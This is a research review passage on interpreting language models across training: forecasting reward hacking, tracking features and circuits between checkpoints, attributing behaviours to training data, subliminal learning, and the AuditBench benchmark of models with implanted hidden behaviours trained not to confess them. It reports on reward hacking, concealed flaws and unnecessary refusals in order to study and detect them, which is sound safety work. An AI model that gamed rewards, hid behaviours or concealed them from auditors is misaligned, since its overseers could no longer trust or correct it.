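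In simplified settings, theory can predict when some stages of development occur. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a modified transformer on a minimal task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length should roughly quadruple that time. Even a more general theory might not help an interpreter decide where to look. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about such a theory in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, but they say that the work so far mainly describes coarse statistics and average cases.

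The forecasts closest to being practical are those of reward hacking. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) compared small language models' answers to the same prompts at successive checkpoints. A change counted as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while a separate language model judged the answer less helpful. Abahana then used a simple statistical model to predict these cases from measurements at the earlier checkpoint, including the reward, the judges' scores, the reward model's uncertainty and the answer's length. The statistical model had an ROC-AUC of 0.82, meaning it would rank a random case of hacking above a random case without hacking 82% of the time.

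The predictions would be less useful in practice than that figure suggests. Hacking made up 6.6% of the test cases, or about 38 of 576. The statistical model correctly flagged about 30 of them but also raised about 150 false alarms. Cases from the same prompts and training runs appeared in both the fitting data and the test data, so the result may not hold for a new run. Some of the success may also be regression to the mean, since an answer with an unusually low reward and an unusually high judge score is likely to move in the "hacking" direction by chance.

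In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict the onset of hacking before a training run begins. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled answers exploit a loophole. For each coding problem, their simulator keeps the probabilities that the model will solve it, hack it or do something else. At each step, the simulator draws outcomes from these probabilities and updates them with a rule learned from earlier runs.

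Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-weight model and used it to predict eight kinds of run with a 4-billion-weight model. The predictions required sample answers that the larger model produced before reinforcement learning, but no data from the runs themselves. The median predicted onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of the same kind. They then used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems, which delayed the onset by 96.6% in real runs.

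This is what advance detection should look like, but it relies on known loopholes, a program that detects when the model uses them, and earlier runs on the same set of problems. The simulator also contains no information about the network's internals, so an interpreter can use it to choose which checkpoints to study, but not which components.

Researchers could supplement such a forecast with an internal signal if they can choose the signal before training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) extracted directions for three concepts from a model before reinforcement learning, then again from versions trained with and without an opportunity to hack. Each later direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original. A developer could therefore pick a direction that represents taking shortcuts, set an alarm threshold, and use both from the first step of the run. The alarm would still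 respond only to a concept the developer had thought to monitor.

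## Whether an interpretation survives further training

In the last experiment described above, directions for three concepts hardly changed during reinforcement learning. If most of a network were that stable, a developer could interpret one checkpoint thoroughly and then, for each later checkpoint, interpret only what had changed since the previous one.

To reuse an interpretation after further training, the developer must be able to match each feature or component with its counterpart in the next checkpoint, so that the old labels can be carried over. The changes must also be few, and the developer must be able to detect them without re-examining everything.

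### Following features through pretraining

Matching features across checkpoints is hard because two sparse autoencoders can learn different features even from the same activations. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) reduce this problem in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* with a method called SAE-Track. They train an autoencoder on the first checkpoint, then start each later checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous one's weights. Feature 500 in one autoencoder then tends to develop into feature 500 in the next.

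This also takes much less training data. For a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the first autoencoder needed 300 million tokens of text, and each later one needed 5 or 15 million. Training autoencoders for all 57 checkpoints in the published schedule takes about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with 17 billion if every autoencoder had started from scratch.

A feature can keep its number while its meaning changes. One feature responded to both senses of the word "firm" at the start of training, but by the end the examples it responded to most strongly were all about companies. Others moved from one word to another, or from a word to a broader concept. Xu and colleagues conclude that strictly tracking the earliest features is impractical. They also found that the features' directions kept changing after the meanings had settled, and became stable only late in training.

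Some of the continuity could come from the method, since each autoencoder begins with the previous one's features. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure backwards, from the last checkpoint to the first, and saw the same overall pattern. This supports the general trend but doesn't show that both procedures matched the same individual features.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues instead trained one crosscoder on 32 checkpoints at once for each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. As in a crosscoder for two versions, the length of a feature's direction at each checkpoint indicates how strong the feature is there. To check this, they trained simple classifiers to detect features from the activations. The classifiers made fewer errors at checkpoints where the directions were longer, with an average correlation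 of −0.87 between length and error.

The run lasted 143,000 steps, and most of the upheaval came in the first 1%:

| Training step | What Ge and colleagues observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Features of the random network are already present |
| Around 128 | These features weaken suddenly, recover, and then slowly decay |
| Up to about 1,000 | The network mainly learns how common tokens and pairs of tokens are |
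| Around 1,000 | Most new features begin to form, and directions turn by almost 90 degrees |
| 1,000–5,000 | Features that depend on the previous token appear |
| 10,000–100,000 | Most features for repeated patterns and wider context appear |

After step 1,000, directions turned more slowly, and most of the new features were present in over 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum, because a feature that forms at step 1,000 is absent from the first 11 of the 32 checkpoints. An interpretation made after that step would have a reasonable chance of lasting, but an earlier one would be nearly useless later in training. More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was modest (0.31 in a sample of 100).

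A crosscoder can also make a lasting concept look temporary. Three features in the smaller model responded to long passages of repeated text, but each existed only during a different part of training. After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint had exactly one feature for this concept. Larger dictionaries divided the concept among more features, so an interpreter would see features repeatedly disappear and new ones appear, even though the network may only have refined when the concept was active. Ge and colleagues say such cases are rare and mostly involve features that are active very often.

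### When accuracy stays level but features change

A feature may persist without continuing to matter. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, estimated how much each feature contributed to a grammar task at two or three checkpoints, and then calculated

share at one checkpoint = |effect there| / sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints compared.

A Pythia model with 1 billion weights went from about 50% accuracy, which is chance, to over 90% at making verbs agree with their subjects between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Its accuracy then stayed level up to 286 billion tokens, but some of the features behind it changed. Across the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, one feature for compound nouns had its entire effect at 4 billion, while one for prepositions had 99% of its effect at 286 billion.

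Many important features did carry over from 4 to 286 billion tokens, so much of an early account would still have been useful. But accuracy stayed level, so a developer relying on it to detect changes would have missed the change involving prepositions. The effects are estimated from gradients rather than measured by disabling each feature, so the individual figures are less certain than the broad pattern.

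### Stable algorithms, changing heads

The evidence on circuits is more hopeful. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked the circuits for four simple tasks as Pythia models trained. In the task they studied most closely, the model must complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna". Some attention heads detect that "Tom" has already appeared. Others pass this information to name-mover heads, which attend to "Anna" and copy it to the output. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit for "Tom".

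The heads that carried out these steps changed during training. In the model with 160 million weights, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, a layer 5 head that had been the main one for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost this function just as a layer 11 head took it on, and performance hardly changed.

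Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had survived by disabling the heads responsible for each step. They divided the effect by the effect of disabling everything that could influence that step. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, this ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the two names. They found no dramatic shift at any checkpoint they tested after the circuit had formed.

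Tigges and colleagues suggest that such stability could reduce the work interpretability research requires. Researchers would not have to discover the algorithm again, but they would still have to do some of the work of locating it, because Tigges and colleagues had to identify the relevant heads again at each checkpoint. A score of 50% also allows for other mechanisms, which could change without affecting the result. For another task, choosing "he" or "she" for a person named earlier, the set of components in the circuit changed substantially even late in training. Tigges and colleagues expect that results may differ for harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms.

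### Heads whose roles change

A head can also remain important while its function changes. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads. Given examples such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo", function-vector heads produce a vector that represents the task of naming capitals. Adding that vector to the model's activations can make it perform the task without useful examples in the prompt.

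In Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, with induction scores as high as those of heads that stayed induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. In models with more than 1 billion weights, disabling induction heads but not the strongest function-vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks taught by examples about as little as disabling random heads did. An interpreter who still labelled a converted head "copies repeated text" would therefore have missed its more important function.

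The conversion may be less complete than it looks. Yin and Steinhardt also consider the possibility that these heads perform both functions, and that their induction scores fall only because they now attend to more things. They think this explanation fits less well with the damage caused by disabling function-vector heads that have low induction scores.

A head can also stay the same while the algorithm around it changes, which is the reverse of the name-mover case. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found this in a small transformer with two attention layers, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. Each training example showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then another image of one of those characters, which the network had to label. It could copy the label from the context or use the one it had memorised, and both were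 correct.

The team swapped the two labels in test examples to tell whether the network was learning from the context or recalling labels it had memorised. At first the network followed the swapped labels, which shows that it was using the context. Later it gave the memorised labels, although it still needed the correct label to appear somewhere in the context. Ordinary training examples would not have revealed this switch.

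The induction heads in layer 2 barely changed during this switch. When Singh and colleagues gave earlier checkpoints the layer-2 weights from the end of training, the networks behaved almost as before, except at the very start of the run. When they froze the first half of the network at some checkpoint, the whole network's behaviour stopped changing. The switch happened in layer 1, where the heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. Someone who examined only layer 2 would have wrongly concluded that the network still learned from context.

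*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reported that in-context learning could disappear while the training loss continued to fall. Earlier researchers had stopped training too soon to see this. According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), the ability also fades in a one-layer transformer that never forms induction heads, so a change in those heads cannot explain every case. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes that a network learning to memorise its training tasks first learns a simplified version of the memorising solution, which happens to work on new tasks too.

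Fading also occurs outside artificial tasks. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) found that versions of the language model BERT could work out a random token's part of speech from context early in training, but later lost much of this ability. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) produced similar shifts between using context and using memory by fine-tuning a full language model. But the ability to use context does not always fade. In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, accuracy on tasks taught by examples rose throughout training. Singh and colleagues made the ability persist in their network by using the same image in the context and the question.

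### Runs with different random seeds

A developer who trains a new model from scratch might hope to reuse an interpretation of the old one. Features do seem to form at roughly the same point in training. Ge and colleagues repeated their analysis on two Pythia models trained from other seeds and found that new features again began to form around step 1,000. A GPT-2 model from Stanford had a similar transition.

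The details carry over less well. According to work cited by Biderman and colleagues, runs that generalise differently because of their seeds can also have different internal mechanisms, so an account of one run may describe the wrong algorithm for another. Even if the algorithm is the same, head numbers from one run don't identify the matching heads in another, because the heads within a layer are interchangeable before training and which one takes on a function is random. Continuing the same run preserves the numbering, but the name-mover example shows that a head can still stop performing the function recorded for it.

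### The cost of keeping an interpretation up to date

A developer who has labelled all 32,768 features of one checkpoint might re-examine 5% of them, about 1,640, at each of the next 20 checkpoints. Together, these updates would take as much work as the original interpretation, while interpreting all 20 checkpoints from scratch would take 20 times as much.

Errors also accumulate. If each label has a 99% chance of remaining right from one checkpoint to the next, then after 20 checkpoints the share of labels still right is

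0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%,

which leaves almost 6,000 wrong labels. An explanation that depends on ten features is in a worse position. If the labels fail independently, the chance that all ten are still right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

Re-examination can correct these errors, but only if it covers the right features:

| Features re-examined at each checkpoint | Labels right after 20 checkpoints |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
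| A random 5% | 89% |
| 5%, chosen so as to include 80% of the newly wrong labels | 96% |
| All those whose labels have just become wrong (about 1%) | 100% |

The last row takes a fifth as much work as the random check and gives a perfect result, but it requires a reliable signal of change. The most obvious signals, changes in a feature's direction or in a head, are poor. They would cause false alarms when a feature's direction turns but its meaning stays the same, as can happen in SAE-Track, and would miss cases where a head's role changes though the head barely does, as in the two-layer network. Comparing the texts that activate a feature most strongly at each checkpoint is a more direct test of its label, but the developer has to intervene on the network again to find out whether the feature's role has changed.

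The 99% figure is only an illustration. No single figure would suit a whole run, because far more labels would fail between steps 512 and 1,000 than between two late checkpoints. Nearly all the evidence on tracking comes from pretraining, so the rate for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning could be quite different.

### What a developer can reuse

An algorithm is the most reusable part of an interpretation, at least for simple tasks. A developer who knows the algorithm knows which kinds of heads to look for and which interventions should damage performance, so a few experiments can show whether it still applies. After the large changes early in training, feature labels from one checkpoint are a reasonable starting point for interpreting a nearby one, provided the developer checks the labels an explanation relies on. Lists of particular heads are less durable and need retesting at each checkpoint.

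Reusing the original account in these ways does not cover mechanisms that were absent from it. In the grammar example, a developer who correctly updated every old label could still miss the feature for prepositions, because it had no old label. To claim that later training added nothing dangerous, the developer would also have to search the new checkpoint for new mechanisms.

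## Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Knowing what data later training added can narrow the search for new mechanisms. Searching checkpoints and rerunning training can identify the stage or dataset that introduced a behaviour, but a single dataset may contain millions of documents. Training-data attribution tries to estimate which of those documents caused the behaviour, usually without retraining the network.

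### Matching text

The simplest methods look for shared wording. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a system that highlights the parts of an OLMo model's answer that also occur, word for word, in its training data. For the 32-billion-weight model, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. It has five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs verbatim in the data and is not part of a longer match.
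2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the answer.

The search is fast because an index sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, so the system can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The search took about 4.5 seconds per answer, and the answers averaged 458 tokens.

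When an OLMo model correctly solved a competition problem, the system found one step of its solution verbatim in the post-training data. That step calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 items from 10. The model may have memorised the line, but it might also have written it without seeing the document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of a model's output.

Text matching also misses influence that leaves no shared wording. If the training documents call Lyon "the seat of the French government" and the model answers that the capital is Lyon, the answer shares no long phrase with them. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and found it ineffective for snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name breaks the match.

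### Influence functions

Gradient methods estimate how the network would change if an example counted for more or less in training. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a Chinese translation of a passage about a dog and a frisbee. The influential examples included English and Chinese sentences about a singer's career, which involved the same task but a different subject.

The standard method is the influence function. Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss L. Now give one example a little extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

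L(θ) + ε × (loss on the example).

At a minimum, the gradient is zero. The extra term adds εg, where g is the gradient of the loss on the example, so the weights have to move by some Δθ that cancels it. A small move changes the gradient of L by HΔθ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Therefore

HΔθ + εg = 0, so Δθ = −εH⁻¹g.

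If t is the gradient of the loss on a test answer, that loss changes by t·Δθ. Dropping the factor −ε leaves the influence score,

tᵀH⁻¹g.

A positive score means that extra weight on the example makes the test answer more likely.

A network with only two weights shows what H⁻¹ does. Let the test gradient be (1, 1) and the curvatures of the loss be 2 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second:

| Example | Gradient | Plain dot product | Divided by curvature |
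|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 / 2 = 0.5 |
| B | (0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 |

The plain dot product ranks A first, but the corrected score ranks B first. The rest of the training data constrain the first weight strongly and the second weakly. As a result, A moves the first weight only half as far as you would expect from its gradient alone, while B moves the second weight twice as far as you would expect from its own. With ε = 0.01, A lowers the test loss by 0.005 and B by 0.012.

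### Repairs for large networks

The original formula works poorly on large networks, according to Barez and colleagues, because its assumptions rarely hold. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient at θ is not zero. Many changes to the weights also barely affect the loss, so H has curvatures close to zero, and dividing by them gives very large, unstable scores.

Bae and colleagues proposed a repair in 2022 called the proximal Bregman response function. It looks for weights near the current ones that lower the loss on the example without changing the network's other predictions much. It minimises

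(change in predictions on the training data) + ε × (loss on the example) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ(now)‖².

When ε is zero, the current weights are the minimum by construction, even if training stopped early. The solution has the same form as before, with G + λI in place of H, where G is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. None of G's curvatures is negative, so adding a positive λ to each one prevents division by zero.

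The choice of λ can change the ranking. If G has the curvatures 2 and 0.5 from the two-weight example, then with λ = 1, A scores 0.33 and B scores 0.40, so B still ranks first. With λ = 3, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.17, so A ranks first again.

G is also far too large to compute, with about 280 trillion entries for a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix. A method called EK-FAC replaces these with two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which together hold about 34 million numbers. One matrix is for the layer's inputs and the other is for the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers and treats the inputs and gradients as independent, then corrects the resulting curvatures.

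TracIn uses the training record instead of curvature. One step of gradient descent on an example, with learning rate η, changes the test loss by about −η(t·g), where t is the gradient of the test loss and g is the gradient of the loss on that example. TracIn's practical version adds up η(t·g) over some of the saved checkpoints, so it relies on those checkpoints being representative of the steps between them.

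At any one checkpoint, TracIn would correctly rank A above B, because a training step on A lowers the test loss more at that moment. But later steps on the rest of the data would pull the first weight back, and the curvature correction accounts for this.

### Retraining without an example, or explaining this run

Researchers can ask what would happen if they retrained the network without a certain example, or how that example affected the existing network. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse these questions. The answers differ because data that come late in training have more influence on the finished network.

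Suppose a network trains on 20 examples, one per step. Each example adds 1 to a logit, and each later step removes 10% of what remains of that contribution. At the end of the run, the last example contributes 1, but the first contributes only 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. If developers retrain many times and shuffle the order each time, every example contributes about 0.44 on average. An investigator explaining this network needs the contributions from its actual run, while a developer choosing data for the next one needs the average.

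Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, address the retraining question directly. Researchers train many networks on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear regression that predicts a network's behaviour from which examples it was trained on. TRAK approximates this with a few networks, so it takes less compute. In 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom instead held the actual run fixed. The proximal response describes changes close to the finished weights, so it doesn't exactly answer either question.

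### How far the methods agree

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the network's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and used every method to score 1,000 random training documents.

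Rankings by methods from different families had little in common. Even within a family, only the two embedding methods produced clearly similar rankings of the whole set. An easier test was whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Across families, only word-overlap and embedding methods predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy.

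Schoenegger and Roth suggest that agreement on pairs explains why quite different methods often do equally well in applications. But their pairwise test fits a coefficient for each test answer, and the coefficient can be negative. A method that ranks every pair in exactly the wrong order would therefore score 100%. For one test answer, the accuracy is about

(1 + |τ|) / 2,

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, so 75% requires a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5. Gradient methods with and without curvature predicted each other well, although their average correlation was negligible. The likely explanation is that their rankings agree for some test answers and are reversed for others, in which case neither method can simply replace the other.

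The families also differ in what they treat as similar. Word-overlap methods often matched documents because of a shared prompt template. Methods from the other families sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about the model's knowledge cut-off date, though the two have little wording or subject matter in common. The study did not retrain any model without the top-ranked documents, so it does not show which methods are right.

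### Attribution to a concept

A single test answer does not represent a general tendency well. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon. The answer also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced it to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the test answer with a direction in the network's activation space. If v is a direction for "evil" and a is the activation at some layer, the method uses the gradient of v·a instead of the gradient of the loss on the answer. With this change, the method traced the same question to training examples about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

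Researchers tested the rankings by retraining models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Each of four datasets was half harmless and half flawed, with flaws such as bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. In every setting, removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait under study, either evil or sycophancy. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a model more evil than one trained on the full dataset. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

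The direction v can be a persona vector, which represents a character trait. Researchers compute one by averaging a model's activations when it is told to show the trait, then subtracting the average when it is told not to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a description of the trait in words is enough to automate this. However, the model must be able to act out the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) marks checkpoints where this fails because the output is incoherent or doesn't express the persona.

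Persona vectors can also flag training data before any fine-tuning takes place. For each training prompt, the projection difference is

v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)].

If the training answer scores 3 along the evil direction and the model's own answer already scores 2.9, training on that example should change the model little. A simpler vector filter uses only the training answer's score, so it would flag the example anyway. Kowal and colleagues show that both methods are rough approximations to Concept Influence that ignore curvature and how a change learned from one text carries over to another.

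| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The first two times exclude estimating the curvature. The fast methods did well when the flawed data resembled the trait, as with misaligned opinions. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, presumably because wrong sums don't look evil, even if training on many of them makes a model worse.

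On a real set of assistant conversations, full fine-tuning raised the base model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score of 67. The lower evil score may be partly due to using less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of training.

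Influence functions can identify which training examples affect a behaviour without making clear why. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used them to choose examples that made emergent misalignment stronger or weaker, but found no convincing account of what the influential examples had in common. Wrong and assertive answers tended to have higher influence scores, yet choosing data by those qualities worked less well than choosing by influence. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a list made for one model may not work for another.

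### Attribution to a component

The same formula can trace a single attention head to its training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) uses only the gradients for that head's weights and replaces the test loss with a measure of how well the head does its job. For induction heads, the measure is how strongly they attend to the token they should copy.

Researchers scored the influence of all the training data from the period when induction heads form in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. They then retrained the models, leaving out or repeating up to 10% of the data. Leaving out the most influential samples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. The same changes to random samples had little effect.

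Many influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and strings of nonsense such as "AczgAczgAczg". A developer cleaning a dataset might well remove such text as noise. Chen and colleagues had a language model write programs that generated similar patterns, and adding the programs' output to the training data raised induction scores by about 10% to 16%. The largest model improved more with patterns taken from the smallest model than with patterns taken from the largest.

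In these experiments, the models' ability to use earlier text rose and fell with the induction heads. This is stronger evidence of a link than the coincidence in timing that Olsson and colleagues reported for large models. It isn't conclusive, because repetitive text might also teach a model to use context through another mechanism, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such confounders remain possible.

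The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence, but no small set of them was essential. Models trained without the influential samples eventually reached similar induction scores, and the heads continued to develop even when 95% of the samples in the period had no effect on the weights. The team ranked samples for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights but did not retrain those models, so the causal evidence comes only from very small networks.

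This method needs a known component, and no complete circuit is known for refusal. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) instead fit a linear formula that uses 75 features from a sparse autoencoder to predict how likely a Llama model with 3 billion weights is to begin with "I can't". They then take one training step on each of 200 examples and measure how the formula's coefficients change. A coefficient can change because the feature's activity has changed, or because refusal has become more or less likely at the same level of activity.

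One training example taught the model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, it tied a feature for violent scenes more closely to refusal. It also tied a feature for describing religious and ethnic groups more closely to refusal, and a feature for copyright requests more closely to compliance.

Habibi and colleagues used such profiles to find examples that seemed to teach the wrong thing, had people review them, and retrained without them. On 200 test prompts, half of them harmful, a language model judged whether each model had refused or complied correctly:

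| Model | Correct | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 74% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% |
| Reviewed examples removed | 84.0% | 96% |

Filtering reduced unnecessary refusals and raised accuracy by 4.5 points (nine prompts out of 200) compared with training on the full set, though accuracy remained slightly below the original model's. The team used only one random seed and did not test removing random examples, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the filtering. The formula is also a weak summary of the model. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusal with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

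### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues discovered the hardest case for attribution, subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data with no visible connection to the trait. In the usual experiment, a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of random numbers. Researchers discard any output that contains more than numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

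A person who read every training example would find only numbers, and a text search for "cat" would return nothing. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to express both the teacher's trait and related ones, so a test for only the teacher's trait may miss part of the effect.

Attribution doesn't depend on what the data appear to be about, so it might work here. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested this on three models, with three animals for each, in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026). They compared gradient methods with divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. Schrodi and colleagues had already found that excluding these tokens from the training loss largely suppresses subliminal learning.

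Weckbecker and colleagues found that, for a Qwen model and the target "dog", training on only the 10% of tokens that EK-FAC ranked highest had the same effect as training on all of them. EK-FAC was less reliable for "elephant". When they ranked whole sequences instead of tokens, it had no detectable effect in three of the nine combinations of model and animal. Divergence tokens were usually the best guide at the token level, while simple gradient similarity did little. The team found no consistent explanation for why a method worked in one case and failed in another.

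All these methods also had a large advantage because the researchers knew which trait to look for. EK-FAC needs a test answer such as "dog", and finding divergence tokens requires other teachers with different preferences. An investigator who suspects nothing about animals would have neither the test answer nor the other teachers.

It is unclear how common subliminal learning is outside experiments. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depends strongly on the rank of the LoRA adapter. Wolves appeared in 8.9% of a Qwen model's answers before fine-tuning, 20.8% after training at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models,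 so it may or may not use LoRA.

### What the data and the mechanism each explain

Nief and colleagues also tested where in the prompt the student's adapter mattered. During training, every prompt began with the standard instruction that tells the model it is Qwen. Most of the animal preference returned when they switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen", but it almost vanished when they switched the adapter on everywhere else. The preference apparently depends on that word, which explains why the rank-32 model named wolves in only 12.9% of its answers when the instruction was missing.

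Ranking the training examples could not have revealed this gate, because attribution relies on differences between examples and every example contained the same instruction. Finding the mechanism behind a behaviour can show what triggers it, and so which new prompts are likely to produce it. It can also show where to intervene in the network without retraining it.

Knowing the mechanism behind a model's preference doesn't show where the preference came from. The Activation Difference Lens recovered "cat" from the activations of a model subliminally trained on number sequences, but training on stories about cats could have left the same trace. A developer needs the training data to tell which it was, and needs attribution or retraining to find which parts of the data to change before training the next model.

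Removing the most influential examples may only delay a mechanism's formation, as happened with induction heads, because the model can still learn it more slowly from the remaining data. Influence scores for one behaviour also don't reveal others, such as a backdoor learned from the same data.

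## How much knowledge of training helps auditors

Attribution starts from a known behaviour, which an auditor usually doesn't have at first. The auditor has limited time to examine a model and report whether it has a hidden flaw and, if so, what it is. A clue from the activations or the training data helps only if the auditor notices it, follows it up and draws the right conclusion.

### AuditBench

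*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an auditor gets that far, using 56 models built with known flaws. All are versions of Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, appear only in special circumstances.

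To implant each behaviour, the team trained some models on a mix of 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones. It trained others on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team also trained them not to confess. An automated attacker extracted confessions, and a language model rewrote them to remove the admission. The team trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers through supervised fine-tuning. It trained the other half with KTO, which also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write, and which made confessions rarer.

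The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations. In the default configuration it could only chat with the model and add to its system prompt. The other 12 each added one tool:

- Four tools changed how the agent questioned the model. It could choose the first words of an answer (prefilling), have the model write the user's message (user sampling), have it continue plain text without any chat format (text completion), or read the results of Petri, an automated auditing program.
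- Five white-box tools used the model's activations: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, and activation oracles, which are language models that describe activations in words.
- Three "scaffolded" tools had a second language model write up to 100 varied inputs for prefilling, user sampling or text completion, and returned all the results at once.

| Configuration | Success over all 56 models |
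|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri results | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

### The effect of how the flaw was trained in

Success rates varied widely between the groups of models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models that had supervised training against confession, and in 82.6% of runs on those that had KTO instead. Since the method's overall average was 58.0%, its average on transcript-trained models must have been only about 31%.

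White-box tools followed a similar pattern. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with supervised training against confession, but left it at about 34% on the matching transcript-trained models. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. In the hardest group, transcript-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

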